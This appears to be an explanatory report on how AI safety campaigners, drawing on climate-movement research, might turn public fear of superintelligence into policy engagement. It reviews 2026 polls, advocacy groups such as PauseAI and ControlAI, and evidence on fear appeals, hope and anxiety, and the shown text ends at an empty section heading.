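# Turning public fear of advanced AI into policy engagement: methods and evidence from AI safety and climate campaigns

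## Public fear of advanced AI and the groups that organise it

Many people now fear artificial intelligence (AI) for reasons beyond lost jobs and faked videos. Since 2023, executives of the leading AI companies and scientists who invented the methods those companies use have publicly warned that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control and kill everyone. Most of these warnings concern *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability at virtually all mental tasks. Advocacy groups try to turn this fear into political pressure by asking frightened people to write to lawmakers, join local chapters, vote and march. Some groups want a ban on superintelligence, some want a *pause* in developing more capable general AI until stated safety conditions are met, and others want narrower safety laws.

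Climate campaigners have tried for decades to turn public fear of climate change into policy, and researchers have studied them far more closely than they have studied AI groups. Most of the tested evidence on how to do this therefore comes from climate research.

### How many people are worried

Most adults in the United States now report concern about AI. *Concern* here means judging something to be a serious problem, whether or not one feels strongly about it.

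How many Americans count as concerned about advanced AI depends on the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, 38% said they were very concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Because the question asked only about what "could potentially" happen, someone who put the odds at one in a hundred might honestly answer "somewhat". Public First, a London polling firm, asked for something closer to an estimate when it surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Campaigners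 can therefore truthfully cite 17%, 63% or 73% from polls taken in the same month.

Support for regulation is even wider. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed this. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64% said the technology was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

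Support for stopping AI development varies between surveys. Public First found that 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) also found Americans inclined to slow AI development but not to stop it. The surveys differ too much for a strict comparison, but a fair share of those who support a pause seem to choose slowing down when that is an option.

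These September polls coincided with a burst of alarming news, including the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, so some of the worry may fade. Two findings give reason to doubt that it will fade much. Quinnipiac found that 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, more people than before thought AI was moving too fast (Park, 2026, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*).

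The increase is uneven across political groups, though. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in recent polling among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. For anyone hoping to keep the issue out of party politics, this growing divide outweighs the encouraging totals.

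### Why the worry rarely decides a vote

*Salience* is how much an issue matters to people when they vote, talk or set priorities. AI isn't salient to most American voters, who agree that it might be dangerous but choose candidates based on other issues, such as the price of groceries.

In July 2026, Pew asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) lists every answer given by at least 4% of voters. Economic issues totalled 29%, and AI was not on the list. An AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, after September's alarm, found that 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health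 Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). The difference between the two AI results is partly due to method, since the October respondents could pick as many issues as they liked and Pew's had to name one. An election works more like Pew's question. In the midterms on 3 November, about four in ten voters called the economy the top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026).

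Daily experience is part of the explanation. People meet high prices every week, whereas most find AI only modestly useful, a cleverer search engine, as Axios' *The AI twilight zone* put it. It is hard to believe that a tool that drafts emails could cause extinction. The parties also give voters little to choose between on AI. Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI, by far the highest share among the twelve policy areas Pew asked about. Even voters who care a great deal about AI may not know how to vote on it.

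In Punchbowl News' spring survey of senior congressional staff, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% named inflation and the cost of living among the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in November, and 6% named AI or data centres.

Local opposition to data centres is the exception. In Quinnipiac's survey, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and EconoTimes cites a Gallup poll in which 30% of registered voters rated data-centre construction extremely important to their vote. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, argued that public acceptance of AI is tested once the technology has "a physical address". It is less clear whether local anger about data centres can become pressure over superintelligence, because a town can refuse the building without affecting what the company trains elsewhere.

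### Anxiety, despair and efficacy

Two people with the same concern can behave in opposite ways, and three further terms help to say why.

*Anxiety* is persistent distress about a future threat, which may or may not disrupt daily life. A student who has lain awake several nights a week since spring, wondering whether there will be any career to train for, is anxious even if she passes all her exams. *Despair* is the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. Her flatmate, who deletes a petition unread because he believes companies will build advanced AI anyway, is in despair, though he may sleep well. Making him more frightened will not necessarily change that belief.

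Its opposite is *efficacy*, the belief that an action is possible and will help. Someone who once got a pedestrian crossing by repeatedly asking a councillor will expect a letter about AI to have some effect. *Collective efficacy* is the same belief about a group, such as tenants who won one rent dispute together and expect to win the next.

Campaigners often suspect that their audience lacks efficacy, the belief that it can make a difference. Michael Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025, told the news site Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that the public already agrees, and that the task is "not a question of convincing them as much as telling them" they have a voice. Polls support at least his claim that the public already agrees.

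### The groups

Until recently, AI safety was mostly the work of insiders. People worried about catastrophe took jobs in AI laboratories, governments and think tanks and argued for caution there. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, called this advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". The groups below all try, to different degrees, to involve the public.

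PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and relies on volunteers in national chapters. It asks governments to agree to an international pause on the most powerful general AI. Its members write to politicians, hand out leaflets and hold demonstrations, which are usually small. The group does not allow them to break the law. PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, has the same central demand but focuses on Congress. The group's organising director, Felix De Simone, describes it as open to anyone who is worried about AI for any reason and accepts its proposed solutions.

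ControlAI, which started in Britain, wants governments to ban superintelligence outright. The group's *Superintelligent AI* describes its method: tell millions of people about the risk through journalists and online creators, help them contact their representatives, and brief lawmakers directly. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024.

The Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy nonprofit founded in 2014, is the oldest of the six. It is best known for open letters with famous signatories. The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, and the 2025 letter called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public backs it. The institute also funds research and lobbies governments. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020 while still at school. Its mostly young members campaign for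 particular bills, on subjects from deepfakes to safety duties for the largest AI developers.

Stop AI, a group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on advanced AI. It uses non-violent civil disobedience, including blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist whom reports described as a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both publicly condemned violence.

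Some people who share the fear think a mass movement is a mistake. The researcher Anton Leicht argued in 2025 that such a movement would probably succumb to "reductive overtones" and confuse the policy debate with unworkable proposals. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replied, in effect, that specialists underrate the public's ability to understand a complicated subject, though she thought the worry about polarisation was more reasonable.

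Five climate groups serve as comparisons. Citizens' Climate Lobby trains volunteers to meet their own members of Congress and ask for a price on carbon. Fridays for Future grew out of the school strike that Greta Thunberg began in Stockholm in 2018. Extinction Rebellion, which launched in Britain the same year, became known for blocking roads and bridges and inviting arrest. The Sunrise Movement organises young Americans to campaign in elections and for the Green New Deal, a programme of public investment in clean energy and jobs. Friends of the Earth, the oldest of the five, combines local groups with lobbying and lawsuits.

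Rogers acknowledged a weakness in the comparison. Climate groups constantly disagree about tactics but share the goal of slowing and reversing global warming. Screenwriters striking over AI clauses, residents fighting a data centre and researchers worried about extinction have no such common goal, and she was unsure whether they could ever find one.

### Whether the fear is warranted

Informed people disagree about whether any of this fear is reasonable. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Coxon quit Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", the head of alignment science there (work on making AI systems do what people intend) agreed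 that AI could kill humanity. Axios reported that he put the odds of that in the next decade above 10%, and that he still works at the company. ControlAI argues that no method exists to control a system that powerful, so building one anywhere endangers everyone. The 10% figure is a personal judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against, which is a reason to distrust confident low estimates too.

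*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) sets out the critics' case at length. It argues that "AI" names no single kind of thing, since people use the word for chatbots, data centres, statistical methods and imaginary superminds. Fear of "AI" therefore attaches to a fiction, a lone agent with a will of its own. The paper calls this an inverted moral panic. A moral panic is the sociologist's term for an outcry far out of proportion to the actual harm, and in the classic version authorities stir up fear of a marginal group. In this case, the paper argues, the executives of AI companies raise the alarm about their own product and profit from it, because a machine that could end civilisation must be very powerful. Protesters who repeat the warning end up advertising for the companies and drawing attention away from the damage that particular systems already do.

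The argument is strongest on vagueness. A law against "AI" would be hopeless, and campaigners who cannot name the systems they want to stop have a problem. The argument is a weaker reason to think the danger is small, because a warning can be both profitable and true. Profit also explains warnings from chief executives better than warnings from a researcher who resigns.

Politicians tend to suspect a more ordinary motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stoking fear to capture its regulators and get rules that would burden smaller rivals more than itself. Trump has continued to dismiss the warnings about extinction. But this suspicion does not strictly follow party lines. After Coxon's resignation Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and a vocal advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the technology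 needed guardrails.

About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in those leaders, and more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). Much of the worried public is therefore not thinking of the scenario that most of the groups above exist to prevent.

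### From fear to policy

Public fear has to pass through several steps before it changes a law. A person becomes concerned, comes to believe that acting would help, takes a first action and then acts again. When enough people do this, their pressure leads officials to change policy. The order is not strict, since some people sign something on impulse and only later come to believe that acting helps.

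People drop out at every step, and the losses multiply. Suppose a campaign reaches 1,000 concerned people (the numbers here are invented). If 30% of them think a letter could matter, 10% of those write one, and 20% of the writers go on to do something else, the campaign ends with six people still taking part. Doubling any one of the three rates would give twelve. Doubling the original audience through publicity would too, but that is often the most expensive way to get there. The polls suggest that AI campaigns in the United States already have plenty of concerned people to draw on, and that the larger losses come at later steps.

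The last two steps depend on more than the number of people involved. Six constituents who visit the same undecided legislator have more influence than six scattered across the country, and *constituent contact* (a letter, email, call or visit from a voter to the official who represents them) competes with whatever else that official hears. In August 2025, a network of political funds called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry and oppose the others. Policy wins can also be reversed. Safety advocates counted President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI among their main achievements in government, but his successor rescinded it.

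## Judging when fear leads to action and when it leads to withdrawal

Many people who worry about AI do nothing about it. They may not be frightened enough to act, or they may be frightened but see no way to help, in which case a more alarming message could make them withdraw further. Psychologists have tested both explanations, first in health campaigns and more recently among people worried about climate change.

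### Threat, efficacy and the critical point

The best-known account of why fear sometimes backfires is the *extended parallel process model*, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to get people to act on it. Earlier theories explained why many fear appeals worked but not why others backfired, and Witte tried to explain both results with one theory.

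In Witte's (1995) version, set out in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, a person first judges how bad a threat would be and how likely it is to affect her. If the danger seems trivial or remote, she considers it no further and the message has no effect. Witte's example was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988, American health authorities urged about 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and the problem was easy to fix, but few people responded, because most assumed their own house was fine.

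If the threat seems serious and close, people then judge their efficacy. Witte divides this into *response efficacy*, the belief that the recommended action would work, and *self-efficacy*, the belief that one is able to do it. People can have one without the other. Almost anyone can write to a lawmaker, for example, but many doubt that the letter will change anything. When the message offers no information about either kind of efficacy, people rely on past experience.

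The person then weighs her efficacy against the threat, perhaps without noticing. As long as her efficacy outweighs the threat, she works on the danger itself, which Witte calls *danger control*. When the threat seems larger than anything she could do about it, she starts to manage her fear instead (*fear control*). She may avoid the subject, decide that the danger is exaggerated, or resent whoever brought it up. Witte calls the point where she switches the *critical point*. The size of the threat determines how strongly people react, but whether they try to control the danger or their fear depends on their efficacy.

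This implies that more fear should always produce more action among people with high efficacy, and only more avoidance among people with almost none. People in the middle should act more as their fear grows, up to the critical point, and then give up. A group that has succeeded with frightening messages could therefore lose some of its supporters if it makes those messages more frightening.

Witte expected the worst trouble with hazards that people both dread and find unfamiliar, such as nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste. Advanced AI is presumably one of these. After Chernobyl, European governments tried to reassure their citizens that local reactors were safe, but a poll near two French nuclear power stations found more interest in protection than in the level of risk. Only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know about measures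 to protect the public.

### How the model has fared in tests

The model's central claim is that fear works only in combination with efficacy. Peters, Ruiter and Kok, in *Threatening communication*, looked for experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and then measured what people did, which is a harder test than asking what they intend to do. Only six qualified. In those six, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the usual spread of scores within a group. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.)

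Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, pooled a wider set of studies and found that strong fear with high efficacy produced the most behaviour change, while strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensiveness. The model has also done reasonably well outside the laboratory. Roberto, Zhou and Lu (2021), in *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy*, surveyed 164 college students twice during the COVID-19 pandemic, and all their predictions about danger control and social distancing held.

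A larger analysis only partly supports the model. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 participants. Each compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages raised intentions and behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations. The effect was 0.35 when the message included a statement that the recommended action works and 0.18 when it did not. Telling people they were capable of the action made no detectable difference.

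That last result is weaker than it looks, because only one of the 84 manuscripts in the analysis varied self-efficacy information on its own. The 0.18 is a bigger problem for Witte's theory, because if frightened people tend to withdraw when they are given no remedy, messages without one should have had little effect or backfired. On average, they still helped a little. Even messages that cast doubt on the remedy did not clearly backfire. Only 17 comparisons tested this, though, probably because researchers think it unethical to frighten people and then tell them that nothing works.

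The model's prediction that fear can lead to action has better evidence than its prediction that fear can lead to withdrawal. The second prediction may still be worth keeping, because an average can hide a minority who withdraw while everyone else acts a little more.

Bigsby and Albarracín also cite newer experiments that track the same person through different levels of fear. In these experiments, persuasion rises with fear and then falls, which is broadly consistent with Witte's critical point.

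It is unclear how far these findings apply to politics. Four-fifths of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis concerned health, and the eleven comparisons that used environmental messages had an average effect of 0.06, which is close to zero. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, whereas a letter about AI protects its writer only if many other people write and lawmakers then act. Political campaigns will therefore find response efficacy, the belief that seems to matter most in the experiments, the hardest to create.

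### Anger and shared identity

Witte considered a person facing a danger alone. When she discussed people living beside a nuclear reactor, she listed angry protest, denial and avoidance as ways to manage their fear. A political organiser would see the same protest as an attempt to deal with the reactor.

In 2008, the psychologists Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears published the *social identity model of collective action*, which gives three reasons why people protest or otherwise act together. They feel that someone has treated their group unjustly, they believe that the group can do something about it (collective efficacy), and they identify with the group. In the model, identifying with the group motivates people directly and also strengthens the other two motives. Nurses who think of themselves as nurses first will be angrier about a pay cut and more confident that nurses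 can reverse it, and they are also more likely to join a protest simply because other nurses are going.

Van Zomeren and his co-authors tested this by pooling 182 results from earlier research. Injustice, efficacy and identity each had a medium-sized relationship with collective action, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.4 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People who felt anger about an injustice were more likely to act than people who merely judged the situation unfair. These correlations can't be fairly compared with the effects of frightening messages, although they look stronger. A message in an experiment is a brief outside influence, while a correlation with anger also reflects everything that made the person angry.

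Fear is about what may happen, and a person can relieve it for an evening by turning off the news, whereas anger about what someone has done gives an organiser an opponent and usually a demand. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* (Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian survey data that fit this contrast. People who felt more anxious or afraid about climate change took less collective action and were less engaged with the climate movement.

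Fear and anger often occur together. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and found that those most distressed about climate change also tended to think their government was failing to respond and to feel betrayed by it. Betrayal is closer to anger than to fear, so surveys like this are weak evidence that fear moves people to act, since they may be acting out of anger instead.

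People angry about AI can blame specific companies and their executives, who speak publicly and whom most Americans distrust. A shared identity is harder to find because extinction would affect everyone, so the threat doesn't define a distinct group for people to join.

### What a climate anxiety score measures

Studies of climate anxiety can seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. In *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults*, Rodney-Wolf, Eisenschmidt and Schmitz (2026) reviewed 51 studies of people under 25 and found that estimates of how common such feelings are ranged from 18% to 90%. Researchers in those studies had asked about anxiety, worry, concern or distress, sometimes with a single question.

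The most common measure of anxiety in that review was the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, which the psychologists Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia published in 2020. People rate how often each of its 13 statements applies to them, from "never" (1) to "almost always" (5). Eight statements are about thoughts and emotions, such as having trouble sleeping or concentrating because of climate change. The other five are about daily functioning, such as finding it hard to enjoy time with friends or finish schoolwork.

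These statements all describe harm to the person's life, which psychologists call impairment. Rodney-Wolf and colleagues describe worry, by contrast, as repetitive, hard-to-control thinking about a future threat and an attempt to solve the problem mentally. A retired engineer who reads about melting ice every morning, thinks about it on his walk and sleeps well would score high on worry but close to 1 on the Clayton and Karazsia scale. The scale can also miss anxious people who still get everything done.

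*Hope and Fear* (L'Engle, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 521 students at a university in Northern California. Climate change made 61% of them think that humanity is doomed, but fewer than 10% said that thoughts of it had disrupted their sleep, their studies or their time with family and friends on at least half of the previous 14 days. A campaigner who used the first figure to estimate how many students were struggling would greatly overestimate the number.

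Impairment can have effects that people may not notice, such as poorer concentration, which they need for writing letters and attending meetings. An editorial by Innocenti, von Gal and colleagues (2026), *Climate change anxiety*, describes research by Denkova and colleagues in which people with higher climate anxiety did worse on a test of sustained attention, even after the researchers accounted for general anxiety and depression.

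### Whether anxious people act more

In their UK study, Wolstenholme and colleagues measured concern and anxiety about climate change separately in the same people. They analysed answers from 2,087 adults, about half surveyed in 2022 and half in 2023. Four questions measured concern, including how worried people were and how urgent they thought the problem was. Six statements from the Clayton and Karazsia scale measured anxiety. People then rated how likely they were, over the next year, to support disruptive but non-violent protests, take part in community action and persuade friends or relatives to cut their emissions.

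Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with a score 0.51 points higher on the activism scale, which also ran from 1 to 5. Among people with the same level of concern, those with mild anxiety scored 0.63 points higher than those with none, and those with high anxiety scored 1.23 points higher, a large difference of more than one standard deviation.

Two details make the result less dramatic. "High" anxiety meant an average answer anywhere above "rarely", so the 14% of people in that group were not all badly distressed, and the study can't show what happens to the few who are. The activism score also recorded what people expected to do, and some people who say they will take part don't.

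*Adolescents' impairment due to climate anxiety is associated with self-efficacy* (Turcotte-Tremblay, Fortier and colleagues, 2024) used a far larger sample, 45,362 secondary school students in Quebec, but only four questions about climate change. About 9% said that thinking about it made it hard to sleep at least sometimes. These students had more faith in their own power to do something about it, the opposite of what we would expect if distress led to helplessness. Among students who often lost sleep, 49% often believed they could help address the problem, compared with 9.4% of those who never lost sleep.

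This belief was in turn correlated with behaviour. Of the students who never thought they could help, 2.3% often tried to reduce their own contribution to climate change, compared with 55.8% of those who often thought they could. Part of this gap may come from the questionnaire. All four questions had the same answers, from "never" to "almost always", so students who ticked "never" four times out of boredom would have strengthened all of these correlations. The behaviour was also private rather than political.

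Poorer students in Quebec were about 30% more likely than other students to report frequent trouble sleeping because of climate change, but no more likely to change their behaviour.

In the Northern California survey, L'Engle and colleagues asked students what they had done in the previous 12 months, which is better than asking about intentions. Activism had similar correlations with negative emotions (0.33), positive ones such as hope and determination (0.31) and impairment (0.30). When the researchers considered the two kinds of emotion together, the positive ones had a slightly stronger link with activism. Their negative scale combined fear and nervousness with anger, disgust, frustration and guilt, so it cannot separate fear from anger. Their activism scale was just as broad, covering protests and contacting politicians but also reading a book about the environment. A quarter of the students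 had joined a climate protest, while 72% had decided against buying some product. Only 17% of the students who received the survey completed it, probably those who cared most.

Other studies conflict with these findings. Wolstenholme and colleagues cite a survey by Ogunbode and colleagues in which climate anxiety was associated with activism in only 12 of 32 countries. Clayton and Karazsia found no link between anxiety and behaviour in two American samples. L'Engle and colleagues describe a study in the Philippines in which more anxious young people took more climate action only if they thought their actions would make a difference. This is what Witte would have predicted, and it could explain why the results vary so much from place to place.

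Journalists and campaigners are most likely to quote Hickman's ten-country survey, which found that 59% of young people were very or extremely worried about climate change and that 45% thought their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. The survey measured their feelings about climate change and their opinions of government, but not whether the worried young people took any action.

### Which comes first

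If anxious people are more active, anxiety may have moved them to act. Activism may also have made them anxious, since activists read more bad news than other people and spend time with others who read it too. Both explanations fit a Turkish survey by Ediz and Yanik, in which 103 climate activists had higher climate anxiety than 203 non-activists, and anxiety also rose with knowledge of climate change.

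Attention to climate change could produce both anxiety and activism. People who never think about the subject won't worry about it or protest, so a sample with many of them will show a correlation between anxiety and activism even if neither affects the other. An organiser might reasonably think attention is the most likely source of much of the correlation, but the surveys cannot establish this.

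Surveys that question people only once can't distinguish between these explanations. The UK, Quebec and California studies were of that kind, as were 41 of the 51 studies that Rodney-Wolf and colleagues reviewed. Wolstenholme and colleagues calculated that concern affects activism partly through anxiety, but their calculation assumes that order of events rather than testing it. L'Engle and colleagues think that most of the influences run in both directions. Innocenti and colleagues call for studies that establish which came first. A good study would measure people's anxiety and activism, measure their activism again months later, and check whether anxious people had become more active than calm people who started out equally active.

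Experiments on fear appeals establish cause because researchers randomly assign who gets the frightening message, but they mostly concern condoms, cigarettes and vaccines. The climate surveys are closer to politics, but they don't establish that anxiety causes action. Organisers can fairly conclude that anxious people are often willing to act, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them as paralysed. But the evidence doesn't show that making calm people anxious will turn them into activists. If anxiety is mainly a by-product of activism or attention, trying to increase it would make people lose sleep without helping the campaign.

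The climate findings may also not apply well to AI. Someone worried about the climate can fly less or eat less meat, and much of the research counts such choices as action. For someone worried about superintelligence, the nearest equivalent is probably cancelling a chatbot subscription, which few people would expect to prevent extinction. Almost everything that might help requires acting with other people, so an AI campaign depends more on collective efficacy, which most of these surveys barely measured.

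### Telling usable concern from avoidance and despair

An organiser talking to a stranger at a stall has no questionnaire, but can use the signs below to judge whether the person's fear is likely to lead to action or withdrawal. These are untested rules of thumb based on the two models and the surveys.

How upset someone seems, or how gloomily they talk, is a poor guide to whether they will act. In the California survey, 61% of students thought of humanity as doomed, yet 86% agreed that collective action would help to combat climate change, so many must have believed both. Someone who says humanity is doomed may still join a campaign.

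Questions are more informative. Someone who asks what a bill would do, who their representative is or whether letters ever work is already thinking about the danger, not just their fear. Even a doubtful question is a good sign, because people who have given up don't usually ask. Anger at a company or a government is also promising, especially if the person says "we".

Avoidance is harder to spot because it resembles lack of interest. Someone who dismisses the danger as hype may be protecting themselves from a frightening idea, or they may have considered the arguments and found them weak, as many informed people have. One way to find out is to ask, "If you were sure a letter would help, would you send one?" Someone who sees no serious danger will say no because they see nothing to fix, while someone in despair will say yes but add that it won't help. Sceptics deserve a discussion of the arguments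 or a polite end to the conversation. Treating their disagreement as a symptom of fear would be insulting and probably mistaken.

Despair usually extends to every option. Someone who thinks letters, meetings, votes and marches are all useless is probably in despair, while someone who rejects letters but might come to a meeting has a view about tactics. If someone also mentions weeks of lost sleep or trouble at work, that matters for their own sake, whatever they do for the campaign.

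Suppose two people, Ruth and Owen, hear the same talk on AI. Both leave badly frightened and rate the threat at 8 on an invented scale from 0 to 10. Ruth once helped her neighbours save a bus route, and she rates the chance that a campaign would achieve something at 9. Owen has written to his representative twice about housing and received the same form letter both times, and he rates that chance at 4.

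In Witte's terms, Ruth's efficacy exceeds the threat and Owen's does not. She takes her representative's address and asks when the group meets. He says it was very interesting and leaves before the questions end, so to the speaker he looks less worried than Ruth.

Suppose the speaker, disappointed by how few people volunteered, gives a more frightening talk the following month, and both Owen and Ruth attend. The threat rises to 10 for each of them. Owen was already past his critical point and is now further past it. Ruth has now passed hers too, because her score of 9 is below the threat, and she may begin to doubt that writing a letter is a sensible response to the end of the world. The second talk has gained no volunteers and may have lost one.

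This example is simplified, since people don't weigh threat and efficacy on the same scale. The averages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis suggest that Owen is more likely to do a little less than Ruth than to start denying the threat. He might still respond to a different approach. The organiser could ask him what happened with the housing letters, agree that a form letter is a discouraging reply, and tell him about a true case in which a group of constituents changed a lawmaker's mind, if there is one.

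## Choosing what to say and what to demand

The speaker in that example changed only how frightening the talk was. A campaign must also choose which danger to describe, how much hope to offer and what to ask of lawmakers. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on frightening messages and a handful on messages about AI. They have hardly tested political demands, so campaigners have to choose their demands based on arguments and the history of other movements.

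A message can change what people believe or intend to do without changing what they do, so it matters which of these each experiment measured. For example, someone may leave a talk convinced that AI is dangerous and tell a researcher that she will write to her representative, but never do so.

### What frightening messages change

On average, frightening messages persuade people. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants, many of them in experiments on smoking, cancer screening or dangerous driving. The messages shifted a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action helps or that people can manage it, when they presented the danger as both severe and likely to affect the reader, and when they asked for a single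 action instead of a repeated one.

In one of the pooled experiments, which involved about 700 people including comparison groups, Chu (1966) tested frightening messages that offered a remedy of low, medium or high efficacy and recorded what people did. The effects on behaviour were 0.36, 0.52 and 1.71 standard deviations, respectively. Few experiments find differences that large, but the direction fits the overall result.

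Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages reliably backfired, even when they offered no remedy. But some individual experiments did find that they backfired. In a 1966 experiment by Leventhal and Watts with 52 smokers, those who received the more frightening message were much less likely to get the health check it recommended (a difference of 1.57 standard deviations). Non-smokers, who presumably had less to fear from the result, were unaffected.

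The advantage for one-off actions is more useful to a campaign that wants 5,000 emails before a Thursday vote than to one that wants people to come to monthly meetings for two years.

Attitudes also seem easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a frightening message, and found no difference in how many then had the injection.

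In a much larger climate experiment, a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change helped with one outcome and seemed to harm another. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises, including this message, or to a control group that read a literary passage. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-searching task, and the researchers paid for one tree per completed page.

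The doom message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other exercise. It also appeared to reduce the number of trees people earned, and none of the 11 exercises increased that number. Among people who doubted climate change or were only moderately convinced of it, the doom message reduced support for climate policy.

Doom may make people give up, an explanation Vlasceanu and colleagues consider. But the exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may simply have run out of patience for the task at the end. About half of all participants completed all eight pages, which left limited room for improvement. And searching through numbers to get a tree planted takes effort, but it isn't political. The result is still a warning to any campaign that judges its videos by how often people share them, because it may pick the gloomiest one without learning whether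 the sharers did anything else.

Messages can sometimes increase political action. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, people used an app to record their own climate actions for 56 days. Those who received moral arguments for acting recorded civic and political actions at a 34% higher rate than the control group, but these actions included looking up information and talking to friends as well as joining a campaign group. People who received the arguments recorded at least one such action on 18 days, compared with 16 in the control group.

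### Two kinds of hope

Campaigners who worry that fear will paralyse people often add some hope. Whether this helps seems to depend on what people are hopeful about. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim's *Hopium or empowering hope?* pooled 46 results and found that more hopeful people were slightly more engaged with climate change (a correlation of 0.18), but the link varied with what they were hopeful about.

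In December 2013, researchers asked 1,310 American adults about two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt about global warming. They left out people who were sure it wasn't happening. *Constructive hope* is the expectation that people will act together to reduce the problem, while *false hope* is the expectation that nature, technology or a higher power will fix it without them. *Constructive doubt* is the worry that others won't do enough. *Fatalistic doubt* is the belief that nothing can be done, which is close to despair.

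People with more constructive hope were somewhat more willing to take political action, such as writing to officials or signing a petition (a correlation of 0.19), as were people with more constructive doubt (0.14). The two also reinforced each other, so that hope went with greater willingness to act among people who thought others were doing too little. False hope and fatalistic doubt each correlated at −0.43 with willingness to act. Many people held both of these seemingly contradictory beliefs, either of which leaves a person with nothing to do.

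The figure for false hope probably exaggerates its harm. The researchers measured false hope with statements such as the claim that "we don't need to worry" because nature will take care of the problem. People who agree with that are unworried as well as hopeful, and unworried people rarely write to officials.

An earlier survey, from April 2013, suggests that constructive hope might come from seeing other people act. Researchers asked Americans who accepted that global warming was happening to say in their own words what made them hopeful about reducing it. The most common answer was that nothing did (17%), but almost as many people (16%) mentioned the efforts they saw others making. For an AI campaign, that would mean telling people, for example, that 30 neighbours came to last month's meeting, if this is true.

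### Extinction or everyday harms

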